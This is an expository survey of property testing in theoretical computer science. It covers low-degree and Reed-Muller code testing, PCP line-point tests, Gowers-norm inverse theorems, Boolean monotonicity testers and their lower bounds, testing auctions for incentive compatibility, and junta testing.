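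When q is a power of a prime p, the standard subspace test needs more dimensions, (d + 1)/(q − q/p) rounded up. Noga Ron-Zewi and Sudan designed a sparser test that queries only part of a subspace. For p = 2, it is built from a pattern covering at most 3q of the q² points of a plane. But their lower bound on its rejection probability was so small that, with the repetitions needed, the test used about as many queries as the standard one. *Optimal Testing of Generalized Reed-Muller Codes in Fewer Queries* (Minzer and Zheng, 2023) proved that the sparse test rejects almost as often as its number of queries allows. At q = 256 and d = 10,000, this reduces the exponent in the query count from 79 to 40 plus a constant.

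| Field | Where the tester queries f | Queries per round |
|---|---|---|
| q prime, above 2d | d + 2 points on a line | d + 2 |
| q prime, at most d | subspace of dimension t = (d + 1)/(q − 1), rounded up | q^t |
| q = 2 | subspace of dimension d + 1 | 2^(d+1) |
| q a higher power of a prime, at most d | part of a subspace, t as above | (3q)^(t + constant) |

*Improved Optimal Testing Results from Global Hypercontractivity* (2022) notes that subspace tests had previously been proved optimal in this sense only for relatively small fields. In the newer method, if f fails on only a few subspaces, those subspaces must cluster, so there is some point where almost every subspace through it fails. Changing f at that point raises the pass rate. Repeating this until every subspace passes turns f into a low-degree polynomial, and the number of changes bounds the distance between that polynomial and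 the original f.

An adversary who erases t entries after each answer hinders low-degree testing more than linearity testing. *Optimal Testing of Reed-Muller Codes with an Online Adversary* (2026) proves that any tester needs at least ((log_q t)/d)^d queries. The best earlier testers over prime fields used on the order of (log t)^(3d) queries, and the paper improves on them with a tester that takes part of its sample at random.

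### Lines and planes in proof checking

Much of the work on low-degree tests came from probabilistically checkable proofs (PCPs), which a verifier can check by reading a few random places. The prover writes the proof as a table of values of a low-degree polynomial over a large field of q elements. Two different polynomials of degree at most d agree on at most a d/q fraction of points, so a wrong polynomial differs from the right one almost everywhere, and a few random queries can expose it. This works only if the table is close to some low-degree polynomial. A dishonest prover could write anything, so the verifier has to check this with a low-degree test.

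The prover can save queries by supplying a second table that lists a polynomial for every line. The verifier then reads the polynomial for one line and checks whether it agrees with f at a random point on that line. *A Simple Algebraic Proof of the PCP Theorem* (2026) still uses this form of the test, for q above a constant times d³.

Stronger PCPs depend on what we can conclude about f when the two tables match in only, say, 10% of such checks. We can conclude nothing from a match rate of (d + 1)/q, because on any line some polynomial of degree at most d agrees with f at d + 1 points. For higher rates, Raz and Safra proved that f agrees with some low-degree polynomial on a noticeable share of points, but their test used planes, which have q² points, instead of lines, which have q. Two planes in three-dimensional space usually meet in a line. The polynomials listed for them either coincide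 on that line or agree on at most d of its q points, so inconsistent entries are easy to detect. This argument doesn't work for lines, because two distinct lines share at most one point.

Arora and Sudan, in *Improved low-degree testing and its applications*, gave an algebraic argument for lines, but it required q to be above the order of d⁴, or 100 million at d = 100. For a long time, a tester therefore had to use either a huge field or planes, which need more resources than lines. Harsha, Kumar and colleagues (2023) removed the need to choose in *An Improved Line-Point Low-Degree Test*. They proved that, for q proportional to d, if f matches the listed polynomials at a rate epsilon above a fixed power of d/q, then some polynomial of degree d agrees with f on almost an epsilon fraction of all points.

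The number of lines also matters because it largely determines the length of the PCP. In *On derandomizing the line-point low-degree test*, Harsha, Kopparty and colleagues (2026) asked whether a small set of directions is enough for functions of two variables. They give a counterexample with q = 2^20, about one line in a thousand, and polynomials of degree 512. In it, a function matches such polynomials on an average of about half the points of these lines, but has almost no agreement with any two-variable polynomial of comparable degree. They also prove that a number of directions depending only on epsilon is enough once q exceeds the square of the degree d by a large enough factor, though the resulting polynomial may have degree 2d. Some increase in degree is unavoidable. For example, x^d·y^d has degree at most d on every horizontal and vertical line, but its total degree is 2d. The counterexamples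 need fields of small characteristic (the prime p of which q is a power), and it is open whether other fields allow better bounds.

### Weak passes over bits

Mathematicians studied weak passes over bits in terms of uniformity norms, which Timothy Gowers introduced to find arithmetic progressions in dense sets of integers. If a function on bits passes the degree-d test with probability p, its Gowers uniformity norm of order d + 1 is the 2^(d+1)-th root of 2p − 1. The norm is 1 for a polynomial of degree d and close to 0 for a random function.

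Agreement with a polynomial always raises the pass rate, but possibly by very little. For a function that agrees with some quadratic on 75% of inputs, the guaranteed pass rate on the degree-2 test is only 50.2%. The converse is harder to prove, but an inverse theorem shows that a pass rate noticeably above one half implies noticeable agreement with some polynomial.

For d = 2 this is true, and the proof uses linearity testing. If f passes the degree-2 test unusually often, then its derivative in many directions a correlates with some linear function. The map from a to this linear function then passes the linearity test unusually often. But its output is a string of n bits, and the Fourier proof covers only single-bit outputs. Gowers, Green and colleagues (2023) filled this gap in *On a conjecture of Marton*. They proved that if a function from bit strings to bit strings passes the linearity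 test with probability 1/K, it agrees with some linear function on at least a cK^−C fraction of inputs, where c and C are positive constants.

This follows from their main result, the polynomial Freiman-Ruzsa theorem. If A is a set of bit strings and the sums of two members of A form a set at most K times as large as A, then some subgroup no larger than A has at most 2K^12 shifted copies that together cover A. The theorem applies to testing through the set of pairs (x, f(x)), because when f often passes the test, many sums of two pairs are also in the set. Liao (2024), in *Improved Exponent for Marton's Conjecture in F_2^n*, lowered the exponent to 9, and *Marton's Conjecture in abelian groups with bounded torsion* (2024) extended the theorem to other finite fields.

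At d = 3 the analogous statement is false. Let S₄ be the XOR of the ANDs of all sets of four input bits. It equals 1 exactly when the number of ones in x is 4, 5, 6 or 7 modulo 8. Lovett, Meshulam and Samorodnitsky (2007), in *Inverse Conjecture for the Gowers norm is false*, showed that S₄ passes the degree-3 test noticeably more than half of the time, although its correlation with every cubic is exponentially small in n. For large n its fourth derivative behaves like the XOR of three ANDs of independent random bits, so the pass rate is 9/16, or about 56%. *The distribution of polynomials over finite fields* (2007) contains the same counterexample, found independently. A pass rate of 56% therefore doesn't imply that some cubic predicts f noticeably better than chance.

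The pass rate does reflect structure, but of a more general kind. Tao and Ziegler's *The inverse conjecture for the Gowers norm over finite fields* (2011) proved that the inverse theorem holds for every degree if one also allows non-classical polynomials, whose values are fractions modulo 1. One example is the fractional part of |x|/8, where |x| is the number of ones in x. Its fourth derivative is always 0, so it counts as a cubic, and it determines S₄.

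Over the integers modulo a prime p, ordinary polynomials are enough for norms of order up to p. The early proofs gave no bound on how much correlation a given norm guarantees, and the first explicit bounds for higher orders were extremely weak. Milićević (2026), in *A quasipolynomial inverse theorem for the U^k(F_p^n) norm in the high characteristic*, proved that if the norm is at least c, the correlation is at least exp(−(log(2/c))^C), where C does not depend on c. This is only slightly weaker than a fixed power of c, the form of bound already known for quadratics. Milo and Moshkovitz (2026), in *Nearly-polynomial inverse theorem for the U^d norm in degree d+1*, proved a bound even closer to a fixed power when f is a polynomial whose degree is two more than the degree being tested.

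## Testing whether a function is monotone

A function on n bits is monotone if changing an input bit from 0 to 1 never changes the output from 1 to 0. AND, OR and majority are monotone, and XOR is not. For two inputs x and y, x ≤ y means that y has a 1 wherever x has one. A monotone f satisfies f(x) ≤ f(y) whenever x ≤ y, and a pair of inputs that breaks this rule is called a violated pair.

Many decision rules should be monotone. A higher bid should never lose an auction that a lower bid would have won, and an extra qualification should not turn an acceptance into a rejection.

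Linear functions and polynomials satisfy equations that a tester can check at random points. Monotonicity constrains only pairs of inputs with x ≤ y or y ≤ x, and most pairs are not comparable in this way. At n = 100, two random inputs are comparable with probability below one in a trillion. The tester therefore has to construct comparable pairs, and the number of queries it needs depends on how far apart the two inputs in each pair are.

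In *Monotonicity testing over general poset domains*, Fischer, Raskhodnikova and colleagues showed that the distance from f to monotone, meaning the number of values one must change to make f monotone, equals the largest number of violated pairs that have no input in common. For example, the function "not x₁" outputs the opposite of the first bit. Each input with x₁ = 0 forms a violated pair with its copy that has x₁ = 1, so half of all values must change. No function is further from monotone than this, because every function agrees with a constant on at least half of its inputs, and constants are monotone.

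### The edge tester

The inputs form the corners of an n-dimensional cube whose edges join inputs that differ in one bit. Goldreich, Goldwasser and colleagues, in *Testing Monotonicity*, proposed checking random edges:

1. Draw a random input x and a random position i.
2. Query f at x and at x with bit i flipped.
3. Reject if f is 1 where bit i is 0, and 0 where bit i is 1.

If x ≤ y, one can walk from x to y along edges by turning on one bit at a time. A function with no violated edge is therefore monotone. The harder step is to show that a function with few violated edges is close to monotone. Repairing the edges one by one doesn't prove this, because changing a value to fix one edge can violate others.

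*Lecture Notes on Testing Monotonicity* (Goldreich, 2016) presents a proof that repairs the function one direction at a time. Round i swaps the two values at the ends of every violated edge in direction i. These swaps never increase the number of violated edges in another direction j, which can be checked on any four inputs that differ only in bits i and j. Their values form a 2 × 2 table, with direction i running down the columns, and the swaps sort each column. If one column is out of order and the other reads 0, 1 from the top, sorting makes the columns identical, so both rows are in order. In all other cases, sorting either changes nothing or amounts to exchanging the two rows, so the number of out-of-order rows stays the same.

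After n rounds the function is monotone. Each round changes two values per violated edge in its direction, and the number of such edges is at most what it was in f. If f has V violated edges, the rounds therefore change at most 2V values in total, so f's distance delta from monotone is at most 2V/2^n. The cube has n·2^(n−1) edges, so the tester rejects with probability 2V/(n·2^n), which is at least delta/n.

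The tester therefore needs on the order of n/epsilon queries. For n = 100 and epsilon = 1%, checking about 11,000 edges is enough to reject with probability 2/3, whereas eliminating candidate functions would take nearly 10^30 queries.

The bound delta/n is tight up to a constant factor. The function "not x₁" is at distance 1/2 from monotone, but only edges in the first direction violate monotonicity, so the tester rejects it with probability 1/n. Picking some directions more often than others doesn't help, because the tester would then reject "not x_i" with probability below 1/n, where i is the direction it picks least often. For XOR, by contrast, about half of all edges violate monotonicity, whatever n is.

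### Longer jumps

Let n = 10,000. For the function "not x₁", one edge in 10,000 violates monotonicity, so a tester needs about 30,000 edge checks for 95% confidence. Suppose the tester instead draws a random x and turns 100 of its zeros into ones to get y. The pair violates monotonicity if the first bit is among those 100. Each bit is equally likely to be included, so this happens with probability 100/10,000, or 1%, and 299 pairs are enough for the same confidence.

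Jumps much longer than √n can miss every violated pair. A random 10,000-bit input has about 5,000 ones, and 95% of inputs have between 4,900 and 5,100. Suppose a function equals "not x₁" in this band, 0 below it and 1 above it. About 48% of its values would have to change to make it monotone, but both inputs of any violated pair lie in the band, so they differ in at most 200 bits.

Shorter jumps can fail too. Flipping 100 bits never changes the XOR of all bits, so a tester that only makes such jumps always accepts XOR. A longer path crosses more edges, but f's value may change back before the path ends, and the tester queries only the two ends.

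For this reason, the tester in *On Monotonicity Testing and Boolean Isoperimetric type Theorems* (Khot, Minzer and Safra, 2015) draws the length at random from the powers of 2 up to √n. At n = 10,000, the lengths are 1, 2, 4 and so on up to 64. A random pair shows that "not x₁" isn't monotone with probability 0.18%, so about 1,650 pairs give 95% confidence. A tester that guesses the best length needs only 299 pairs, but one that always uses length 1 needs about 30,000. Pairs of length 1 also show that XOR isn't monotone.

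The path tester provably rejects a function at distance epsilon from monotone with probability at least on the order of epsilon²/√n, up to logarithmic factors, so about √n/epsilon² queries are enough to detect such a function. The tester is non-adaptive and never rejects a monotone function.

When epsilon is below 1/√n, the edge tester's query count, n/epsilon, is the smaller of the two. At epsilon = 1/√n, both counts equal n^(3/2), which is about a million queries for n = 10,000 and epsilon = 1%. Khot and colleagues show that no one-sided, non-adaptive tester that checks random pairs can do better at that epsilon.

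### The directed isoperimetric inequality

An isoperimetric inequality gives a minimum size for the boundary of a set in terms of its volume. Here the set consists of the inputs where f is 1, and its boundary consists of the edges along which f changes. In the classical inequality, the number of boundary edges divided by 2^n is at least a constant times p(1 − p), where p is the fraction of inputs in the set. Grigory Margulis and Michel Talagrand proved stronger inequalities that also depend on how the boundary edges are spread over the inputs.

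The directed versions count only violated edges and replace p(1 − p) with the distance from monotone. *Directed Hypercube Routing, a Generalized Lehman-Ron Theorem, and Monotonicity Testing* (2024) calls the appearance of this distance a big mystery.

Let v(x) be the number of violated edges at x if f(x) = 1, and 0 otherwise. The analysis of the edge tester shows that the average of v(x) is at least epsilon/2. This average could come from a few inputs with many violated edges each, or from many inputs with one each. Deeparnab Chakrabarty and C. Seshadhri proved a directed version of Margulis's inequality and obtained the first tester that uses fewer queries than the edge tester for large n, about n^(7/8). Xi Chen, Rocco Servedio and Li-Yang Tan reduced the exponent to 5/6.

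Khot and colleagues proved the directed version of Talagrand's inequality:

average of √v(x) ≥ c·epsilon/(log n + log(1/epsilon)),

where c is a positive constant. Under the square root, an input with 100 violated edges counts only as much as ten inputs with one each. Concentrating the violations on few inputs therefore requires many more of them in total.

A slightly stronger form of the inequality implies a regular pattern of violated edges. For some d, a share sigma of all inputs have about d violated edges each, no input in the pattern has many more, and sigma·√d is at least about epsilon. The path tester then rejects with probability about sigma²·d/√n. Since this equals (sigma·√d)²/√n, it is at least about epsilon²/√n. Pallavoor, Raskhodnikova and Waingarten (2019), in *Approximating the Distance to Monotonicity of Boolean Functions*, improved the inequality and used it to estimate a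 function's distance from monotone.

### Why non-adaptive testers need √n queries

Fischer and colleagues proved that non-adaptive testers with one-sided error need at least on the order of √n queries. In *Sublinear Algorithms*, Raskhodnikova (2025) teaches a version of the proof that uses the truncated functions described above as the hard functions. For each position i, the function f_i equals "not x_i" on inputs with between n/2 − √n and n/2 + √n ones, 0 on inputs with fewer ones, and 1 on inputs with more. All n functions are a constant distance from monotone.

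A one-sided tester can reject f_i only if it has queried two comparable inputs in the band that differ in bit i. Such inputs differ in at most 2√n bits, so each pair can reveal a violation in at most 2√n of the n functions. A tester that makes q queries has at most q²/2 pairs, which suggests a lower bound of only n^(1/4) queries.

But most of these pairs are redundant. If we draw a line between every two comparable queries, then remove lines that close a loop until no loops remain, at most q − 1 lines are left. If two comparable queries differ in bit i, some line on the remaining path between them must also join queries that differ in bit i. So q queries expose at most (q − 1)·2√n functions. To expose two thirds of the n functions, the tester needs more than √n/3 queries, which is at least 35 at n = 10,000. Later work extended the √n bound to non-adaptive testers with two-sided error, up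 to logarithmic factors.

These functions are easy for an adaptive tester. It finds two inputs in the band with different answers, picks a path between them that stays in the band by alternately turning bits on and off, and uses binary search to find the step where the answer changes. That step is a violated edge, and at n = 10,000 the search takes about 13 queries. For many years, the best lower bound for adaptive testers was therefore only of order log n, which follows from the general conversion of adaptive testers into non-adaptive ones.

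### Hiding a different variable in each cell

Binary search works because the same bit controls the answer throughout the band. In 2016, Aleksandrs Belovs and Eric Blais made binary search fail by dividing the band into a huge number of cells, each with its own secret variable. They proved that every adaptive tester needs about n^(1/4) queries. *Boolean function monotonicity testing requires (almost) n^(1/2) queries* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes a version of the construction.

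The construction uses 2^√n random terms, each the AND of √n randomly chosen variables. An input in the band satisfies a given term with probability about 2^−√n, so it satisfies about one term on average. A constant fraction of inputs satisfy exactly one term. A term's cell is the set of inputs that satisfy that term and no other. The function is 0 on inputs that satisfy no term and 1 on inputs that satisfy at least two.

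Each cell has a randomly chosen secret variable s. Inside the cell, f equals x_s in one family and "not x_s" in the other. The first family is monotone because turning bits on can only add satisfied terms, so an input can only move from satisfying no terms to satisfying exactly one (a cell), and from there to satisfying several. Functions in the second family are typically a constant distance from monotone. A tester must tell the two families apart, and by Yao's principle it is enough to show that no deterministic tester can do so with few queries.

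To distinguish them, the tester has to query two inputs in the same cell that differ in the cell's secret variable. Suppose n = 10,000 and the tester has found an input x in some cell, so all 100 variables of that cell's term are 1 in x. If it turns off 100 of the roughly 5,000 ones at random, the term stays satisfied with probability 13%. If it turns off 1,000, the probability falls to about two in ten billion. The tester can't just turn on 1,000 zeros instead, because the resulting input would be outside the band.

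Each query therefore seems able to check only about √n variables, so covering all n would take about √n queries.

### The quadratic speed-up

Chen, Erik Waingarten and Jinyu Xie found a faster attack in 2017. The tester first looks for variables that are not in the term. It repeatedly picks √n random coordinates where x is 1 and sets them to 0. If the resulting point is still in the cell, it records those variables as safe. After about n^(1/4) queries, it has found on the order of n^(3/4) safe variables.

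From then on, it can change more variables at once. It sets n^(3/4) random zeros to one and the same number of safe ones to zero, which keeps the number of ones unchanged and the term satisfied. Each of these queries checks n^(3/4) variables, so n^(1/4) queries cover a constant share of all n. At n = 10,000, ignoring constant factors, ten queries produce a safe set of 1,000 variables and ten more cover all 10,000.

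In general, q queries cover about q²·√n variables instead of q·√n, so the Belovs–Blais functions cannot give a bound above n^(1/4).

Chen, Waingarten and Xie added a second level to slow the attack down. They divided each cell again using random clauses, each the OR of √n variables. An input belongs to a smaller cell if it makes exactly one of these clauses false. All variables in that clause must be 0, so changing many randomly chosen 0s to 1s will probably make the clause true and take the input out of the cell. This construction gives a lower bound of about n^(1/3) queries.

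The construction again can't give a stronger bound. For n = 1,000,000, a tester can spend 100 queries building a safe set of 100,000 variables for one term, then reuse that set in ten of the smaller cells below the term. Ten queries in each cell check about 100,000 variables. Every cell has its own secret variable, so with 200 queries in total, the tester gets about a million chances to hit one. Adding a third level of the same kind doesn't help, because a tester can pick one term at the top and attack the two levels beneath it.

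### One secret for the whole function

In November 2025, Chen and colleagues noticed that this attack checks mostly the same variables in every cell, because it takes them from one safe set. The number of variables checked, summed over all cells, is n, but far fewer of them are distinct. So they used a single secret variable s for the entire function, which means that checking the same variables again in another cell doesn't help the tester.

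The construction has an even number of levels, alternating between terms and clauses. In the monotone family, f is constant on each of the smallest cells, with the value 0 or 1 chosen by a coin toss. In the other family, a coin toss sets f to x_s or "not x_s" in each cell. Until the tester has queried two inputs in the same cell that differ in bit s, all its answers within a cell agree and look like one coin toss in either family. To have a good chance of finding such a pair, the tester needs same-cell queries that together differ in a constant share of all n variables.

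Each additional level limits how quickly the safe sets can grow. With L levels, q queries cover at most q^(1 + 1/L)·√n distinct variables, up to constant and logarithmic factors. The exponent of q is 3/2 for two levels and approaches 1 as L increases, so the speed-up disappears. Setting this bound equal to n and solving for q gives the number of queries a tester needs.

| Levels | Variables that q queries cover | Queries needed |
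|---|---|---|
| 1 (Belovs and Blais) | q²·√n | n^(1/4) |
| 2 | q^(3/2)·√n | n^(1/3) |
| 4 | q^(5/4)·√n | n^(2/5) |
| 10 | q^(11/10)·√n | n^(5/11) |

For every constant c > 0, a construction with enough levels gives a lower bound of order n^(1/2 − c) for adaptive testers with two-sided error. The bound holds even if the tester learns which cells each queried input falls into. Chen and colleagues sketch an attack that matches the bound for each number of levels, so a better bound needs more levels or a different construction.

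As the number of levels grows, the share of inputs that reach one of the smallest cells falls exponentially, and so does the distance from monotone. For c close to 0, the theorem therefore applies only to very small epsilon. It left open whether some tester needs only n^0.49 queries at epsilon = 0.001.

Minzer (2025), in *A Distance Amplification Lemma for Monotonicity*, closed this loophole a month later. Minzer applies f to k separate inputs and combines the k answers with a monotone function T, an OR of ANDs over separate groups of answers. If f is monotone, the combined function is too. Now suppose that f is epsilon-far from monotone and that exactly one AND is true, so all answers in its group are 1. If the group is large compared with 1/epsilon, it almost certainly contains several inputs that belong to violated pairs of f. Replacing one of them with its partner changes that answer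 to 0, which changes the combined function's value from 1 to 0. If the partner lies above the original input, this gives a violated pair of the combined function. Minzer shows that enough such pairs exist to put the combined function at a constant distance from monotone, however small epsilon was.

A tester for the combined function can be run on f by making k queries to f for each query it makes to the combined function. Minzer concludes that adaptive testers need n^(1/2 − o(1)) queries at some fixed distance, where o(1) tends to 0 as n grows. No one has yet proved a lower bound of √n up to logarithmic factors. According to Minzer, proving one seems to require a construction whose distance shrinks much more slowly as c approaches 0.

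### What adaptivity can and cannot save

Chen, Waingarten and Xie conjectured in 2017 that adaptivity does not help in testing monotonicity. The new bounds confirm this up to factors smaller than any fixed power of n, so the non-adaptive path tester is nearly optimal in its dependence on n. Chen and colleagues also prove that a tester needs at least √n queries, up to logarithmic factors, if it sends them in a constant number of batches and can use earlier answers only between batches.

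*Adaptive Boolean Monotonicity Testing in Total Influence Time* (2018) gives an adaptive tester whose number of queries depends on the function's total influence, which is the average number of input bits that change the output when flipped. On functions with low total influence, it can use fewer queries than the path tester.

Adaptivity also helps in testing unateness, a closely related property. A function is unate if negating some of its input bits can make it monotone. For example, "not x₁" is unate, but XOR is not. For constant epsilon, non-adaptive one-sided testers need about n queries to test unateness, but an adaptive tester by Chen and Waingarten needs only about n^(2/3). At n = 1,000,000, this is 10,000 queries instead of a million, ignoring logarithmic and constant factors. A tester for unateness has to find one case where raising a bit raises the output and another where raising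 the same bit lowers it.

All these numbers apply when distance is measured with every input counted equally. *Testable Testing* (2026) proves that, in a setting where the inputs may follow another distribution, non-adaptive testers need at least 2^(c·n^(1/4)) queries or samples, for some constant c > 0.

### Lists, grids and other orders

A function on the simplest ordered domain is a list of m numbers, which is monotone if it is sorted. Testing whether the list is sorted takes only about 1/epsilon queries if the entries are zeros and ones, but on the order of (log m)/epsilon if they can be any numbers.

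Goldreich describes a tester based on binary search. It picks a random position i, reads the entry there, and searches for that entry as if the list were sorted, breaking ties between equal entries by position. It rejects if the search does not end at i. If the searches for two positions i < j both succeed, they separate at an entry that is at least as large as the one at i and at most as large as the one at j, so those two entries are in order. The entries at all passing positions therefore form a sorted list, so in an epsilon-far list at least a fraction epsilon of positions must fail. For a million entries and epsilon = 1%, 110 searches of up to 21 queries each are enough, or about 2,300 queries in total.

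A logarithmic number of queries is necessary. Raskhodnikova presents log₂ m lists, each at distance 1/2 from sorted, such that every pair of positions is out of order in exactly one list. If a non-adaptive tester's q queries include a violated pair, they also include one at neighbouring queried positions, so the tester can find violations in at most q − 1 of the lists. The lower bound of order log m also holds for adaptive testers with two-sided error.

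A hypergrid has n coordinates that each take m values, combining the list and the cube. In *Improved Testing Algorithms for Monotonicity* (1999), Dodis, Goldreich and colleagues gave a tester that uses on the order of (n/epsilon)·log m·log r queries for functions with r possible outputs. For functions with one-bit outputs, the isoperimetric method reduces the dependence on n. *Directed Isoperimetric Theorems for Boolean Functions on the Hypergrid* (2022) gives a tester that uses about m·√n queries for constant epsilon, and Hadley Black, Chakrabarty and Seshadhri later removed the factor m, using n^(1/2 + o(1)) queries. *Isoperimetric Inequalities for Real-Valued Functions with Applications to Monotonicity Testing* (2020) extended the method to functions on the cube with real-valued outputs.

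A function on a directed acyclic graph (DAG) is also called monotone if its value never falls along an edge. *Testing Monotonicity of Real-Valued Functions on DAGs* (2026) gives a tester for such functions whose query count grows as the cube root of the number of edges. It also proves that for some graphs, every non-adaptive tester needs nearly this many queries.

### Testing whether an auction rewards honesty

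An allocation mechanism, such as an auction, takes bids from n participants and decides what each receives and pays. It is incentive compatible if no participant can gain by bidding something other than their true value. Participants often can't inspect the mechanism. *On testing the incentive compatibility of single-parameter allocation mechanisms* (Milionis and Pires, 2026) studies how many queries participants would need to check whether a mechanism is incentive compatible.

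They use a theorem that Roger Myerson proved in 1981 for participants whose preferences can be described by a single number. Suitable payments exist exactly when no participant's allocation falls as their own bid rises while the other bids stay fixed. This condition is weaker than requiring that no allocation fall when several bids rise together. Suppose two participants can each bid 0 or 1. If both bid 0, both receive an item. If only one bids 1, only that participant receives an item, and if both bid 1, neither does. Raising both bids from 0 to 1 loses both participants their items, but neither can lose an item by raising only their own bid, so the rule satisfies Myerson's condition.

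Long jumps therefore do not help here. Milionis and Pires prove that, with bids of 0 or 1, a one-sided tester can reject only after querying both ends of a violated edge. If it has not, some valid rule matches every answer it has received. On each input the tester has not queried, this rule gives each participant exactly what they bid. No edge that touches such an input is violated, because a participant who bids 0 there receives 0, and one who bids 1 receives 1.

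This makes the problem harder than ordinary monotonicity testing. Suppose a mechanism gives every participant what they bid, except for one unknown participant i, who receives the opposite. This mechanism is at distance 1/2 from every valid one, but only edges in direction i are violated. The edges among q queried inputs run in at most q − 1 different directions, so a non-adaptive one-sided tester needs more than 2n/3 queries. With 10,000 participants, that is at least 6,668 queries, whereas the number needed for ordinary monotonicity testing scales with √n, which is 100.

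Milionis and Pires prove that every tester for a mechanism with n participants needs at least on the order of n/epsilon queries, up to logarithmic factors, even if it is adaptive and has two-sided error. A non-adaptive tester with one-sided error nearly matches this bound, using on the order of n·(log m)/epsilon queries when bids range from 0 to m. It picks a random participant, fixes the other bids at random, and compares the participant's allocation at two of their possible bids. If the mechanism is epsilon-far from monotone, the participant's allocation as a function of their bid is on average at least epsilon/n away from monotone.

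Checking the payments as well takes about the same number of queries, but the tester's running time can then grow exponentially with m. A faster tester needs more queries. Ruling out every violation takes on the order of 2^n queries, even when every bid is 0 or 1.

The distance measures how many outcomes would have to change, not how much a participant could gain by lying. One wrong price can make lying very profitable, but if correcting that price would make the mechanism exactly incentive compatible, a tester may accept the uncorrected mechanism.

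## Testing whether a function depends on only a few inputs

The edge tester for monotonicity compares f at two inputs that differ in a single bit. The same comparison can show that f depends on that bit. A function of 1,000 bits may use only five of them, and a tester can check this without identifying which five.

The influence of a bit is the probability that flipping it changes f's value at a random input. In the majority of three bits, each bit has influence 1/2, because flipping it changes the result exactly when the other two disagree. Every bit of an XOR has influence 1. Each bit of an AND of ten bits has influence 1/512, since it matters only when the other nine are all 1. A bit is relevant if its influence is above 0, and a k-junta is a function with at most k relevant bits.

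### One named bit

To test whether f depends on bit i, the tester queries f on a random input and again with bit i flipped. If the answers differ, the tester rejects the claim that f ignores bit i. Fairness auditors make the same comparison when they resubmit an application with one attribute changed.

The influence of bit i is the fraction of input pairs differing only in bit i for which f gives different answers. The distance from f to the nearest function that ignores bit i is half the influence, because each pair with different answers needs one change. If that distance is at least 1%, the influence is at least 2%, and testing 55 random pairs (110 queries) finds a pair with different answers with probability at least 2/3. Ruling out an influence of 1% or more at 95% confidence takes 299 random pairs, all with matching answers.

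Repeating this for every bit would take about 600,000 queries at n = 1,000, and the results could still be misleading. In the majority function on 999 bits, each bit has an influence of only about 2.5%, although together the bits fully determine the value. *Testing Juntas* (Blais, 2010) describes a version that redraws a whole set of bits at random and checks whether f's value changes. For the majority function, redrawing all 999 bits changes the value half of the time.

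### The junta tester

The tester that Blais (2009), in *Testing Juntas Nearly Optimally*, introduced combines this check with binary search:

1. Put each of the n bits into a block chosen at random. No block is marked yet.
2. Draw a random input x, and redraw all bits in the unmarked blocks to get y.
3. If f(x) and f(y) differ, find an unmarked block that matters by binary search, and mark it.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 for up to 12(k + 1)/epsilon rounds. Reject as soon as k + 1 blocks have marks, and accept if the rounds run out first.

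The binary search builds an input z that takes half of the differing blocks from x and the other half from y. Since f(x) and f(y) differ, f(z) must differ from one of them. The tester keeps z and that input, which differ in half as many blocks, and repeats the step until the pair differs in a single block. That block must then contain a relevant bit. A k-junta has relevant bits in at most k blocks, so the tester never rejects one.

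Suppose for now that every bit has its own block, and let J be the set of marked bits. If f is epsilon-far from every k-junta and J has at most k members, redrawing the bits outside J changes the value of f with probability at least epsilon. Fixing the bits outside J to any values turns f into a k-junta, which must disagree with f on at least a fraction epsilon of inputs. Since this bound holds for every choice of fixed values, it also holds on average when the values are random, and that average is the probability that redrawing changes the value of f.

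### A case with 1,000 bits

Let n = 1,000, k = 5 and epsilon = 1%. Blais's proof requires 10^20·k^9/epsilon^5 blocks, far more than the 1,000 bits, so the tester can put each bit in its own block. A search among 1,000 bits takes at most ten queries.

If f is 1% away from every 5-junta, each round has at least a 1% chance of finding a new relevant bit until six have been found. By the binomial distribution, 680 rounds find six with probability above 2/3. The rounds use 1,360 queries and the searches use at most 60, for a total of at most 1,420. The general formula gives 7,200 rounds because it uses a cruder bound and allows for larger blocks.

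The tester rejects many functions much sooner. If f is the XOR of six bits, redrawing the unmarked bits changes f half of the time while any of the six remain unmarked. The tester then takes 12 rounds on average and rejects f after roughly 80 queries.

In an encyclopedia entry also called *Testing Juntas*, Blais estimates the number of relevant bits by running the tester with k = 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on until it accepts. If it accepts at k = 8, f is probably close to an 8-junta, and the rejection at k = 4 proves that f has at least five relevant bits.

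### Why n drops out

The number of rounds depends only on k and epsilon, so the query count can depend on n only through the binary searches. With one block per bit, each search takes about log₂ n queries. Grouping the bits into s blocks removes this dependence, because each search then takes log₂ s queries however many bits the blocks hold.

Using blocks saves a modest number of queries in practice. With a billion bits, the six searches in the example would take 180 queries without blocks and 60 with 1,000 blocks. But the saving reflects a difference between testing and learning. A learner needs about log₂ n yes-or-no answers to identify one relevant bit among n. A tester only has to count relevant bits, so it just needs to know that they lie in different blocks.

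With too few blocks, the test can undercount the relevant bits, because two in the same block count as one. If there are six relevant bits, the probability that at least two share a block is 21% with 64 blocks and 1.5% with 1,000. As in the birthday problem, the number of blocks must grow roughly as k² to keep this probability low. The harder case is a function with many relevant bits of small influence, where a few blocks might together contain most of the influence. Blais proved that this is unlikely. Only a limited number of bits can have a large influence in the sense that matters here, and random blocks separate those. The remaining bits are spread across so many blocks that no k blocks capture much of their effect. With enough blocks, a function that is epsilon-far from every k-junta usually remains at least epsilon/2 away from every function that depends on only k of the blocks. Later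 work showed that on the order of k² blocks are enough.

### The bounds, and what adaptivity saves

In total, Blais's tester uses on the order of k·log k + k/epsilon queries. For constant epsilon, no tester can improve on this by more than a constant factor. In *Near log-convexity of measured heat in (discrete) time and consequences*, Sağlam (2018) used a bound from communication complexity to prove that testing whether f is an XOR of k bits takes at least on the order of k·log k queries. The result carries over to juntas because an XOR of k + 2 bits agrees with every k-junta on exactly half of all inputs. A junta tester must therefore distinguish XORs of k bits from XORs of k + 2, which is the hard part of Sağlam's problem. Current methods for tolerant testing, where the tester must also accept functions that are merely close to a k-junta, need far more queries, about 2^(k^(1/3)) according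 to *Quantum Advantage in Tolerant Junta Testing* (2026).

Blais's tester is adaptive because it uses binary search. The best non-adaptive tester, from Blais's *Improved Bounds for Testing Juntas*, uses about k^(3/2)/epsilon queries. Chen, Servedio and colleagues (2017) proved in *Settling the query complexity of non-adaptive junta testing* that this is optimal up to logarithmic factors. At k = 10,000, k^(3/2) is a million, while the adaptive tester's k·log₂ k term is about 130,000. A non-adaptive tester can still finish sooner if each query is slow, because it can send all its queries at once.

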